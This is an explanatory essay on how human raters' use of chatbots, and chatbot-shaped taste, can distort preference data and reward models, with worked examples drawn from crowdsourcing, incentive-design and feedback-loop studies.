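A few thousand hoaxes make little difference to a web crawl, but preference data come from far fewer people. About 40 contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, or roughly 800 each. If four of them had copied a chatbot's rankings, about a tenth of the data would have recorded the chatbot's preferences instead of their own. ChatGPT did not exist then, but today's raters can easily consult a chatbot.

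### Forty-six summaries

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, was nicknamed "artificial artificial intelligence" because customers submitted tasks and received results as though from a machine, while people did the work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that workers on one Mechanical Turk task had themselves used a language model for 33% to 46% of what they submitted.

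The task was to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words for $1. The researchers expected this to take four minutes, which works out at $15 an hour. A worker who had ChatGPT do it in one minute would have earned $60 an hour. Around June 1, 2023, 44 workers supplied 46 summaries.

The commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries, so the researchers trained a classifier for this task. Its human examples were mainly 128 summaries that workers had written of the same 16 abstracts for a study published in 2019. For AI examples, the researchers had ChatGPT write 320 summaries from the task's instructions. The classifier correctly labelled 99% of the summaries held back for testing. It classed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as AI when the researchers counted everything it rated more likely AI than not, and 15 (33%) when they required 98% certainty. Because there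 were so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals for these two figures are wide, together running from 20% to 61%.

A log of keystrokes and pasting provided a second check. Workers typed only five summaries entirely in the text box, and the classifier labelled all five human. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still label five in a row correctly about one time in 20. The log is more useful for checking the flagged texts. Pasting alone is little evidence of AI use, because many workers pasted sentences from the abstract. But 13 of the pasted summaries shared almost no continuous passage with the abstract, so their wording came from somewhere else, and the classifier flagged 10 of them.

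This result is weak evidence about raters who choose between two answers. Veselovsky and colleagues picked summarising partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, and they warn that other tasks may differ. A lazy rater can cheat faster by clicking at random than by pasting the question and both answers into a chatbot. A chatbot becomes more attractive if the answers are long or technical, or if the company checks for random clicking. The method also needs text, so it cannot be used on clicks.

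### What researchers notice now

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Most worked in language technology or nearby fields, and many were PhD students. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience.

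The 44% is the share of researchers who had noticed any AI use, so it does not measure how many answers AI wrote. It may be too high for the field as a whole, because researchers who worry about the problem were more likely to respond, or too low, because researchers cannot report AI use they missed. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which they had not been told to avoid.

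Of the 44 researchers, 28 had recognised AI use by the style of the writing and 28 by suspiciously fast work. Nine had heard about it from the workers, and five had used a detector. Nearly all had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions. Most of the 31 had warned workers or included attention checks, ten had disabled copying and pasting, and six had added CAPTCHA puzzles. Another ten had expected AI use but taken no precautions, and five of them were unsure which to take. The paper's abstract reports that half were unsure, but that half is these five people.

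Researchers also differ in how they respond to suspect answers. Twenty-five of the 44 left them out, 12 kept them with a label, and six included them with no special treatment (some did more than one of these). Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, and 13 took no action against anyone. Leaving answers out because of their style also removes those of people who have come to write like a chatbot.

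Velutharambath and colleagues cite later work by Veselovsky and others, which found that such precautions reduce AI use but don't end it. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another platform, admitted using language models for open-ended questions. The true share could be higher if some participants didn't admit it. Westwood warned in 2025 that AI agents can complete entire surveys without human involvement and pass the standard quality checks. The inconvenience of pasting had given raters some reason not to use AI for simple choices, but an agent that reads the page and clicks for itself removes that inconvenience.

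These figures show that a large minority of online workers use AI when a task involves writing, and that the usual precautions do not stop them. None of the figures covers preference ratings.

### Three raters who click the same button

Suppose a company shows raters two answers to a question about getting a deposit back from a landlord. One is short and blunt, while the other has headings and a warning to consult a lawyer. Three raters choose the longer one.

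The copier pastes everything into a chatbot and clicks the answer it recommends. This is relaying, except that the rater passes on a verdict instead of a text. Another rater, the consulter, prefers the short answer at first, but switches after learning from a chatbot that it leaves out a deadline. A third doesn't open a chatbot, but has absorbed the standards of chatbot prose after years of reading it, and now finds an answer without headings and a warning unfinished.

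The rater who consulted the chatbot may well be the best of the three. If the deadline is real, the chatbot has corrected a mistake, as a search engine might have. But the rater's judgement is still less independent than it looks, because other raters may be asking the same chatbot.

| Rater | Checks that can work | Checks that tend to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a model's verdict | Supervision, screen logs, agreement beyond the model's own answers | Repeated questions, simple agreement between raters |
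| Asks a model, then decides | Supervision, screen logs, recording a choice before and after the consultation | Any check that looks only at the final click |
| Has absorbed a model's standards | The same comparisons repeated over years, heavy chatbot users compared with light ones | Supervision, screen logs |

Recording two choices is the easiest of these measures to use with raters who consult a chatbot and have no reason to hide it. The company allows chatbots but has the rater commit to an answer before opening one. This gives the company the rater's own judgement, the revised judgement, and a record of how often raters changed their answers after consulting the chatbot. A rater who copies the chatbot's answers could defeat this by consulting it before the first choice.

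### Agreement beyond the model's own answers

Companies often judge raters by how much they agree with one another, because many comparisons have no correct answer. Copying defeats this check, since two people who consult the same chatbot may agree perfectly. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a score for agreement that the chatbot cannot explain. It works as follows:

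1. The company has a language model judge the same comparisons, or a sample of them.
2. It groups the comparisons by the model's verdict, so that within each group the model always gave the same answer.
3. Within a group, it calculates how often a rater agrees with a colleague about the same comparison.
4. It subtracts how often the rater's choice on one comparison matches the colleague's choice on a different one in the group.
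5. It averages the results over the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

Step 4 removes agreement that comes only from habit. If two raters almost always pick answer A, they will match on unrelated comparisons too, so their agreement doesn't show whether they read the comparisons.

Suppose that when the company's model prefers answer A, careful raters choose A in 70% of comparisons and B in 30%. Two careful raters both choose A in 60% of these comparisons, both choose B in 20%, and disagree in 20%. The table shows how five kinds of rater would score when paired with a careful rater.

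| Rater | Agreement on the same comparison | Agreement on different comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Copies the model | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Careful half the time, random otherwise | 65% | 54% | 11 |
| Gives in to the model on half of their disagreements | 75% | 64% | 11 |

The copier always chooses A, so it makes no difference which comparison the colleague was looking at, and the score is zero. Two copiers paired with each other would also score zero, even though they would agree 100% of the time in both columns and rank as the best raters in the company by simple agreement.

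In practice, a copier's chatbot won't always give the same answer as the company's model. Suppose it picks B in a tenth of these comparisons, all close calls where half of the careful raters also pick B. The copier then seems to share some of the careful raters' judgement and scores 4 instead of 0.

Zhang and colleagues prove that raters can raise their expected score at most slightly by mixing their own view with a chatbot's, if the company's model explains practically all the agreement that copied answers have with the truth and with one another. In their tests of five language models, this condition usually failed, even when the company and the copiers used the same model. A second result requires only that, after setting aside the agreement the company's model explains, careful raters agree with one another more than copiers agree with them or with other copiers. This condition generally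 held when the company and the copiers used the same model, but a real company would have to find out which model its raters use. The second result also protects only against raters who judge some comparisons honestly and copy or guess the rest.

The researchers also tested the score on 10,461 comparisons of model answers, each rated by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some raters with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, clicked at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer, and they varied the mix of cheats across simulations. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat. The average was 85% with their method and 70% with the best older one. In the worst tenth of the simulations, their method stayed around 77%, while the older ones fell to 45% or less, no better than guessing. On a set of comments labelled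 for toxicity, their method led by only 91% to 89%.

Even at 85%, the score would rank about one such pair in seven in the wrong order, so it is better suited to judging a dataset than to dismissing a person. The test also treated the original raters as honest, though some of them may have been copying. The method needs at least two people for each comparison it uses, which adds to the cost.

A larger difficulty is that the score measures what a rater adds to the model, not the rater's honesty. Someone who reads every answer carefully and happens to agree with the model would score zero, like the copier. The last two rows of the example also have the same score, so a low score cannot show whether a rater was inattentive or deferential. Zhang and colleagues set aside people who form their own view and then blend it with the model's, because they consider this complicated and more like malice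 than laziness. But the consulter does this, and it may be common among conscientious people.

### Paying for quality

A company could also try to reward careful work with a bonus. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse how to measure a rater's care and link the bonus to it. Comparing raters with an expert works poorly for preferences, since two careful people can want different things. They propose checking each rater's self-consistency instead, by having raters judge some comparisons twice and counting how often they make the same choice.

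They compare a contract that pays a fixed bonus to raters who pass a threshold with one in which pay rises in proportion to the average score. For each, they calculate how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could observe quality directly. If the company checks n ratings, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the threshold and 1/n with proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its former size with the threshold and to 25% with proportional pay. No other form of contract shrinks it at a faster rate than proportional pay.

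These results depend on Liu and colleagues' assumption that a careless rater flips a coin, and so repeats an earlier choice only half the time. A chatbot might repeat its verdict 95% of the time, while a careful person who hesitates over close calls might do so 80% of the time. A bonus for consistency would then pay a rater who copies the chatbot more than the careful rater, and a better-designed contract would strengthen the incentive to copy.

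The same weakness affects a check for ordinary users, who sometimes see two answers in ChatGPT and click the one they prefer. A company can't have them repeat the choice or give them test questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with a stronger and a weaker model. If μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins among attentive people, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

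chance of choosing the stronger model = ½ + η(μ − ½)

Suppose attentive people choose the stronger model 70% of the time. A user who chooses it 60% of the time then scores 0.5 for attentiveness, and one who chooses it half the time scores 0. But someone who asked a third chatbot to decide might choose the stronger model 75% of the time and count as fully attentive. Ordinary users have little reason to ask a chatbot, since they want the answer and nobody is paying them to compare, so this measure of attentiveness suits them better than contractors.

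Paying raters only for agreement that the model's own answers don't explain would remove the reward for copying, at least on average. It would also pay nothing to an honest rater who shares the model's taste, which a company would find hard to justify. A compromise is to pay everyone a decent hourly wage and use the agreement score only to decide whose work to check more closely. An hourly wage also removes the temptation in the Mechanical Turk task, where finishing four times as fast meant earning four times as much.

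### When many raters shift together

A change in a rater's standards won't show up in bonuses or agreement scores if most colleagues' standards have changed in the same way. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) examine this problem with a different cause, stress. They suggest that raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions may begin to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer stronger emotional support sooner. They call a sustained change of this kind a rater state shift.

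Collecting more ratings does not remove a shift that many raters share. Suppose raters choose the warmer of two answers 50% of the time in their usual state and 70% of the time under strain, and 40% of the ratings come from people under strain. The overall share is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58%

A million ratings would give the same 58%, only more precisely, even if every rater worked alone, as long as the strain pushed them in the same direction. If their judgements also shift together, for instance when a whole team has a bad week, each rating adds less new information than the company assumes. A reward model trained on the ratings would learn the 58% as if it were people's settled preference.

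The arithmetic is the same if long chatbot use, rather than stress, causes the change. The evidence for both causes is thin. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis with five testable predictions, and note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, with less available about those who rank answers. Good evidence links chatbot use to changes in vocabulary, but not to changes in which answers people prefer.

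The proposed audit includes a pilot that looks for traces of the shift in the answers of publicly available models, with minimum effect sizes set in advance. Testing some of the predictions requires records that only the companies have. Public preference data often include the time of each rating, but don't always identify the rater and almost never include workload, breaks or what the person had been reading. To test whether AI has shaped raters' standards, a company would also need to know how much each rater uses chatbots.

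With those records, the company could test this fairly simply by keeping a few hundred comparisons fixed and having raters judge them again every year, mixed in with new ones. If daily chatbot users came to prefer answers with headings and caveats while people who rarely use chatbots did not, that would be evidence that the daily users had absorbed the chatbots' standards. If both groups changed, the cause could be a change in the guidelines or in public taste.

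### Putting raters in a room

Supervision is the most direct way to stop copying and consulting. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend considering laboratory studies or supervised online sessions when a study depends on authentic human responses. One of their respondents already prefers a small in-house group and regularly spot-checks its answers.

For a large company, the limits supervision places on who can take part may matter more than its cost. If supervision adds a notional $10 to the cost of an hour's work and a rater judges 20 pairs an hour, each comparison costs 50 cents more, or $50,000 more for 100,000 comparisons. That is a moderate increase, since a human comparison already costs between one dollar and more than ten. But raters have to live near the office or accept being watched at home, which narrows the range of countries and backgrounds, and specialists whom companies must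 book weeks ahead may refuse to be supervised.

A company could instead supervise a small random sample and use it to estimate how much copying happens elsewhere. Suppose a chatbot's verdict matches 70% of the choices that raters make under supervision and 76% of those they make at home. If copied choices always match the chatbot, the share of copied choices at home is

(76% − 70%) / (100% − 70%) = 20%

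With 1,000 supervised comparisons, the margin of error on the 70% is about three percentage points, so the true share of copying could be from about 12% to 27%. This is precise enough for the company to decide whether there is a serious problem without accusing anyone. The estimate assumes that people have the same preferences in both places and that the comparisons are equally difficult. It would also count some consulters as copiers, because a chatbot that changes raters' minds increases how often their choices match its own.

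### Choosing differently because an AI will learn

Supervision can stop raters from using a chatbot, but they still know that an AI will learn from their choices. Experiments with an economic game suggest that this knowledge alone can change people's behaviour.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30%. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from another participant and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 of the players that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. The other 103 heard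 nothing about training.

The players who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less). The reported statistics imply a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

These players might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, so a second experiment with about 335 people added a group whose AI would face only other participants. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected more than the players who heard nothing about training. The differences were larger than in the first experiment, at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, reports similar results when the researchers told players that nobody in the study would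 meet the AI.

Players gave up little by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if the computer chose that round, or less than a cent on average. Only the players training an AI saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from the offer, and some of them may have behaved better because they felt watched. Showing the other group the same webcam, with a message that researchers were recording their choices, would show whether the difference came from feeling watched or from training an AI.

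The change in behaviour outlasted the training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five studies with the same basic result. They invited players back and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time, but those who had trained an AI before still behaved as they had in the first session. The second session in the 2023 experiments was due within a few weeks, so the change lasted for days or weeks if the later studies kept to that schedule. Ho told Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* that the shift "was habitual", but a single later session can't show whether it would last for months, or what happens to people who rate answers every day.

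In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had people train an AI to respond to offers of money by accepting or rejecting offers themselves. Some expected to make offers to that AI later. A selfish player in this position should accept low offers, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept them too. Players still rejected unfair offers. The researchers take this as a sign that people train AI more by intuition than by calculation, though someone could also decide after careful thought that an AI should refuse an unfair deal.

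These players made their own choices without any suggestions from an AI, but they chose differently than they would have if nobody had mentioned training. For preference data, this may be what the company wants, since it is asking raters how an AI should behave. But it is a problem for a developer who uses such choices to predict what people do in ordinary life. A model trained on this game would overestimate how often people turn down a $2 offer.

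## What does AI-shaped judgement do to a reward model?

A reward model is trained to fit raters' choices, without any record of the reasons for them. It fits a choice the same way whether the rater made it alone, copied it from a chatbot, or chose differently because an AI would learn from it. AI's effect on the reward model depends on how many of the choices it changed and whether it pushed them in the same direction.

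Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a score. If the gap is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

This is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means A wins half the time, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. If A wins a share p of the comparisons, the gap is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In training, the penalty for each comparison is −ln of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The average penalty is lowest when the predicted share equals the real one, so with enough data the scores reproduce whatever mixture of judgements the labels contain.

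### Random errors and errors that lean one way

In this example, answer A is plain, and answer B is AI-like, with the same content plus headings and a caveat. Raters who judge independently prefer A 60% of the time. The table shows what happens if something other than independent judgement produces 30% of the labels. The last column shows how strongly the main model would then favour one answer if training reached its mathematical optimum, with the penalty weight β at 0.1.

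| Labels | A wins | Gap | Change in the main model's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from independent raters | 60% | +0.41 | 58 times more towards A |
| 30% coin flips | 57% | +0.28 | 17 times more towards A |
| 30% favour B four times in five | 48% | −0.08 | 2.2 times more towards B |

Coin-flip labels pull A's share of wins towards 50% but can't take it below that. They shrink the gap between the two answers' rewards, and a company can largely make up for this by collecting more labels and lowering β. Labels that lean towards B can reverse the gap. If s is the share of these labels, A wins 60% − 40% × s of the comparisons, which falls to half when s is 25%. Above 25%, the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that most independent raters would reject, and neither more labels of the same kind nor a different β corrects this.

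The threshold depends on how strongly people feel. If independent raters choose A with probability p and the AI-shaped labels choose it with probability q, the sign flips at

s = (p − ½) / (p − q)

With q still at 20%, an 80% preference for A holds until half the labels are AI-shaped, while a 52% preference flips at about 6%. A few careless raters are therefore unlikely to make a reward model prefer an answer with an obvious factual error, but they could easily reverse a mild preference about headings, tone or length.

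The errors may also cluster, since raters are more tempted to consult a chatbot on technical questions. Suppose a third of the data is technical, and AI shaped 60% of the labels there and 15% elsewhere. The overall share would still be 30%, but A would win 36% of the technical comparisons and 54% of the others. The reward model would learn to favour AI-like answers to technical questions and plain answers to everyday ones, and the company might well mistake this for good judgement.

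### Why agreement can hide the problem

Companies often measure how much raters agree, but in this example agreement is highest when some raters copy a chatbot, which is also the case where the reward model learns the wrong preference. Two independent raters, each with a 60% chance of choosing A, agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If 30% of raters flip a coin instead, agreement falls to 51%. If that 30% all copy the same chatbot, agreement rises to 53%, even though the copiers often disagree with everyone else.

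Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal the problem either, if the same raters judged them. B wins 52% of those comparisons too, so a reward model that prefers B scores higher than one that prefers A.

An experiment on a different kind of label shows how large these effects can be. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 online workers to tag quotes from community conversations by theme. The main set had 200 quotes from discussions of health and vaccination in New York, and five people tagged each one. Some workers saw GPT-4's suggested tags.

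The share of GPT-4's tags that a majority of the five workers also applied was 40% without suggestions and 81% to 87% when the workers saw suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. The share that all five applied rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. GPT-4's measured accuracy against the majority's tags rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its own tags had not changed. The number of quotes under the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19, enough to change what a health department would conclude about why people got vaccinated.

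The workers were still making an effort when they had suggestions. They took no less time than without them, and failed about as many of the questions that tested their understanding of the task. Some of the suggestions may have been right, since a person can overlook a theme that GPT-4 spots, and there was no correct answer to check against. But the higher agreement was not evidence that the tags had improved. Rating two answers is simpler than choosing among 20 themes, so the effect may differ in size in preference data.

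### Readers who like AI prose

A rater can also favour an AI-like answer without consulting anything. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes and three AI models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

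The two groups disagreed about the quality of the AI prose. The odds ratio in favour of AI was 0.13 for the trained writers and 1.82 for the general readers. Judging by the win rates that Chakrabarty and colleagues give for another part of the experiment, each ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, which makes the preferences look stronger than they were. If so, the trained writers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%.

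In the Bradley–Terry model, those shares correspond to a reward gap of −1.02 for the writers and +0.30 for the general readers. A company that hired only the writers would get a reward model that penalises this kind of prose, while one that hired only general readers would get a model that rewards it. The two groups' preferences would cancel out if the writers supplied about 24% of the ratings. The choice of raters can therefore flip the sign of the gap as easily as copying can, even when every rater gives an honest opinion.

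The general readers did not share a consistent preference for AI prose. Their agreement on quality was 0.08, against 0.41 for the writers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), lay judges explained their preferences mostly by flow, organisation and clarity, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and the inner lives of characters. A reader can judge flow in a few seconds, so raters on a deadline probably give it extra weight.

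The general readers probably didn't like AI-like style as such. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, after which Pangram flagged only 3% of its excerpts, down from 97%. The trained writers now preferred the AI excerpts 58% of the time, and the general readers' preference for AI grew to 70%. Fine-tuning presumably improved other things as well, but if the general readers had wanted prose that sounds like a chatbot, their preference for AI would more likely have fallen.

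Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, found a similar split between what sounds human and what people choose. They had 100 people compare answers from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with answers that models wrote from an ordinary prompt. People judged the model's answer less human in 93.3% of 134 comparisons, yet it was the one they said they would like or endorse in 60.4% (95% confidence interval 52% to 68%). Both questions appeared on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other. Even so, people evidently didn't choose the AI answers because they mistook them for human ones.

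By contrast, among 1.17 million real answers on the sites themselves, those that got better votes than others to the same question tended to have more emotional appeal, more memorable wording and slightly less explicit reasoning. When the researchers asked models to write more popular answers, the models added reasoning. People voting on a website may want different things from people comparing two answers for a researcher, and preference data include only the second group's choices.

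### A preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a more general explanation of what raters reward. They argue that raters prefer familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias, and they add it to the reward as a separate term:

reward = true usefulness + α × ln(probability of the text under a base model)

Text that a base model assigns high probability is roughly text that is typical of its training data. If α is above zero, raters score typical answers higher than their usefulness justifies. To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public preference dataset, in which raters had given both answers the same mark for correctness. The more typical answer still tended to get the higher mark for helpfulness, with α at 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another.

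Training then magnifies the bias. At the mathematical optimum, the trained model raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, apart from differences in usefulness. If two jokes are equally funny and the base model tells the first three times as often as the second, a power of 2 makes it nine times as often. Where many answers would do equally well, the most conventional one takes over. (The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't go straight into this formula, because they come from the average probability per token rather than the probability of a whole answer.)

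This is a directional error, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a reward model that estimates people's preferences perfectly can preserve it. The same paper finds that fine-tuning on example answers sometimes leaves a model's answers more varied than the examples.

Some of what *Verbalized Sampling* counts as bias in its estimate of α may be a sound preference for clearer answers. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose is usually more predictable than muddled prose.

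Typicality bias would matter more if AI changed what people find typical. *Verbalized Sampling* cites the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have met often, as one likely cause of the bias. Someone who reads chatbot answers every day might find their structure familiar and so prefer it. This is plausible, but the analysis did not test it, because a base model's probabilities reflect its training text, not what a particular rater has been reading.

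### What would show that AI changed people's taste

None of these studies shows that exposure to AI caused anyone's preferences. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study might have chosen the same excerpts if they had been shown them in 2019. People liked clear, well-organised prose before there were chatbots, and companies trained chatbots to write it.

One approach is to ask the same people again years later. *PRISM-X* (2026) returned to 530 people who had described in 2023 how they wanted an AI to behave. It showed them their old answers, asked whether these still represented their preferences, and had them edit the answers until they did. This is cheap and worth doing, but people may stand by their old answers because they wrote them, and their taste can shift without their noticing. It would also be hard to tell what caused any change, since models and public opinion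 about them changed over the same years. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for preference datasets that cover longer periods, which would help more with detecting changes than with explaining them.

A randomised experiment could test whether using an assistant changes which answers people prefer. Researchers would recruit people who seldom use chatbots and randomly assign them to three groups for three months. One group would use an assistant that opens every answer with a one-line summary, another would use the same assistant with the summary at the end, and the third would get no assistant. Before and after, everyone would choose between pairs of answers that differed only in where the summary appeared. If each group with an assistant moved towards its own assistant's summary position, the assistants must have caused the change, because neither position is better and no outside trend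 would push the groups apart. With 200 people in each group and 20 pairs per person, the experiment could detect a difference of about five percentage points, provided that each person's choices were only weakly correlated. Testing everyone again a few months after taking the assistants away would show whether the new preference lasts. The experiment would test the effect on preferences, as the picture game with "mug" and "cup" did for word choice.

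### A model of the loop

If exposure to AI output does change raters' taste, the result is a feedback loop, because their taste also shapes the models. The arithmetic below illustrates when this loop stabilizes and when it does not, using quantities that nobody has measured.

Imagine that people are used to two headings in a long answer. In each generation of models:

1. Raters reward text that goes a step c beyond what they are used to, so the new model writes at the current norm plus c.
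2. People who read the new model's answers move a fraction a of the way towards it, which raises the norm by a × c.
3. Older books, teachers and a dislike of sounding like AI pull the norm back by a fraction k of the distance it has travelled from its starting point.

If x is that distance, then

change in the norm per generation = ac − kx

The norm stops moving when x = ac/k. If c is one heading, a is 0.1 and k is 0.2, the norm settles half a heading above its starting point of two, so people are used to 2.5 headings and models write 3.5. If the pull is ten times weaker, the norm settles five headings above its starting point, at seven. With no pull, it rises by a tenth of a heading per generation for as long as the loop continues.

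The argument depends mostly on its first step. If people like three headings, whatever they are used to, models stay at three and the norm never goes beyond that, even with no pull. If typicality bias means that raters prefer exactly what is familiar, c is zero and nothing moves. Training could still take models beyond the norm, because it can turn a slight preference for headings into headings in every answer. When Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained writers judge prompted AI prose, c would be negative, and a company that relied on them would push the norm the other way.

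The pull probably varies widely between features. "Delve" became notorious, and podcasters used it less than they would have without ChatGPT. Few people have strong feelings about where a caveat appears in an answer. If the loop exists, it should therefore have the largest effect on features that nobody has listed as signs of AI.

A company might not notice the drift, because with no pull, each new model beats the last by about the same margin, which looks like steady progress. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter in the Bradley–Terry model, so adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. Scores from 2023 and 2026 therefore have no common scale unless raters compare some of the same answers in both years.

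### When does retraining settle?

Statisticians and computer scientists study such loops as performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts who will repay a loan. Customers learn what the model's predictions depend on and change their finances accordingly, so the model stops working. The bank retrains it on the new data, customers adapt again, and so on.

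*Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced the framework, examines when repeated retraining reaches a stable point, meaning a model that already best fits the data its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. Roughly, retraining converges if changes in the model affect the data weakly compared with how sharply the model's error grows as it moves away from its best fit.

The headings example meets this condition only because of the pull. If people have time to adapt fully to each model, one extra heading in the model's answers raises their norm by a/(a + k), which is a third of a heading with the numbers above. The next model then adds a third of a heading, the one after that adds a ninth, and the changes shrink towards zero. Without the pull, people adopt the whole extra heading and the changes never shrink.

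A stable point is not necessarily a good one. The 2020 paper distinguishes a stable point from the model that would perform best once people's response is taken into account, and the two generally differ. A reward model may have stopped changing only because people's taste and the models' style reinforce each other.

Data that the model does not influence can stop the drift in place of the pull. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, reports a proof that generative models trained partly on their own output converge if the share of that output is small enough. The published model most similar to the headings model is in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026). There, users repeatedly pick their favourite from several outputs, the company trains the next model on their picks, and the users' preferences shift with what they have seen. The company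 can also mix in a fixed set of real data. In the headings example, even without any pull from people, the drift would stop at six headings if a fifth of each new model's style came from old answers with two headings, and at three if half did.

### Lock-in

A loop of this kind could also affect beliefs about questions that have a right answer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of users who each gather their own evidence about an unknown quantity. Each user tells a chatbot what they believe, and the chatbot combines these beliefs and reports the result back. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier opinion. They become more confident, and the chatbot's next report reflects that confidence, so the same evidence is counted repeatedly.

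The outcome depends on trust. If the chatbot gives each user's opinion a weight λ₁ and each user gives the chatbot's a weight λ₂, the group reaches the truth as long as

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

Above that threshold, it becomes increasingly certain of something false. Two weights just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold with 100 users, and two just over 0.001 would be enough with a million. Taken literally, this would put every popular chatbot above the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Real chatbots also learn from sources other than their users' opinions, and users check facts elsewhere. The threshold is therefore better evidence of how the double counting works than of how close anyone is to lock-in.

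The paper also reports simulations in which 100 copies of a small GPT model played the users and another copy played the authority they consulted. Opinions converged near one extreme on all four political and social topics, though people may change their opinions less readily than copies of one model.

The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages in WildChat over about a year. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In both groups, the trend turned downwards when a new version replaced an old one, which is what the hypothesis predicts if each version has learned from more recent users. Among the most active 1% of users, the results for all six measures of variety were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Other things can change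 when a new version arrives, and users may ask about a narrower range of subjects without holding a narrower range of opinions. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and ask for randomised trials, which they think AI companies are well placed to run.

The double counting applies to preference data. When a company trains a new model on its users' ratings, those users may rate it highly partly because the old model shaped their taste. The company may then mistake the high ratings for independent confirmation.

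### If tastes have changed, is the reward model wrong?

In the example with answers A and B, one group of labels, 30% of the total, favoured B four times in five, and A won 48% of all comparisons. If the labels in that group came from raters who copied a chatbot, the reward model is wrong about what raters think. But the same labels could also have come from raters who once preferred A like everyone else and now sincerely prefer B. In that case the reward model describes its raters correctly and can only be wrong by some other standard.

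There is a good case for accepting taste that AI has shaped. Few people today would want a model that writes like a Victorian newspaper, and nobody thinks they are mistaken. Taste has always come from what people read, including advertising and what they had to study at school. A company that kept using its 2022 ratings would impose the preferences of about 40 contractors on people who no longer share them, and it would have to justify doing so.

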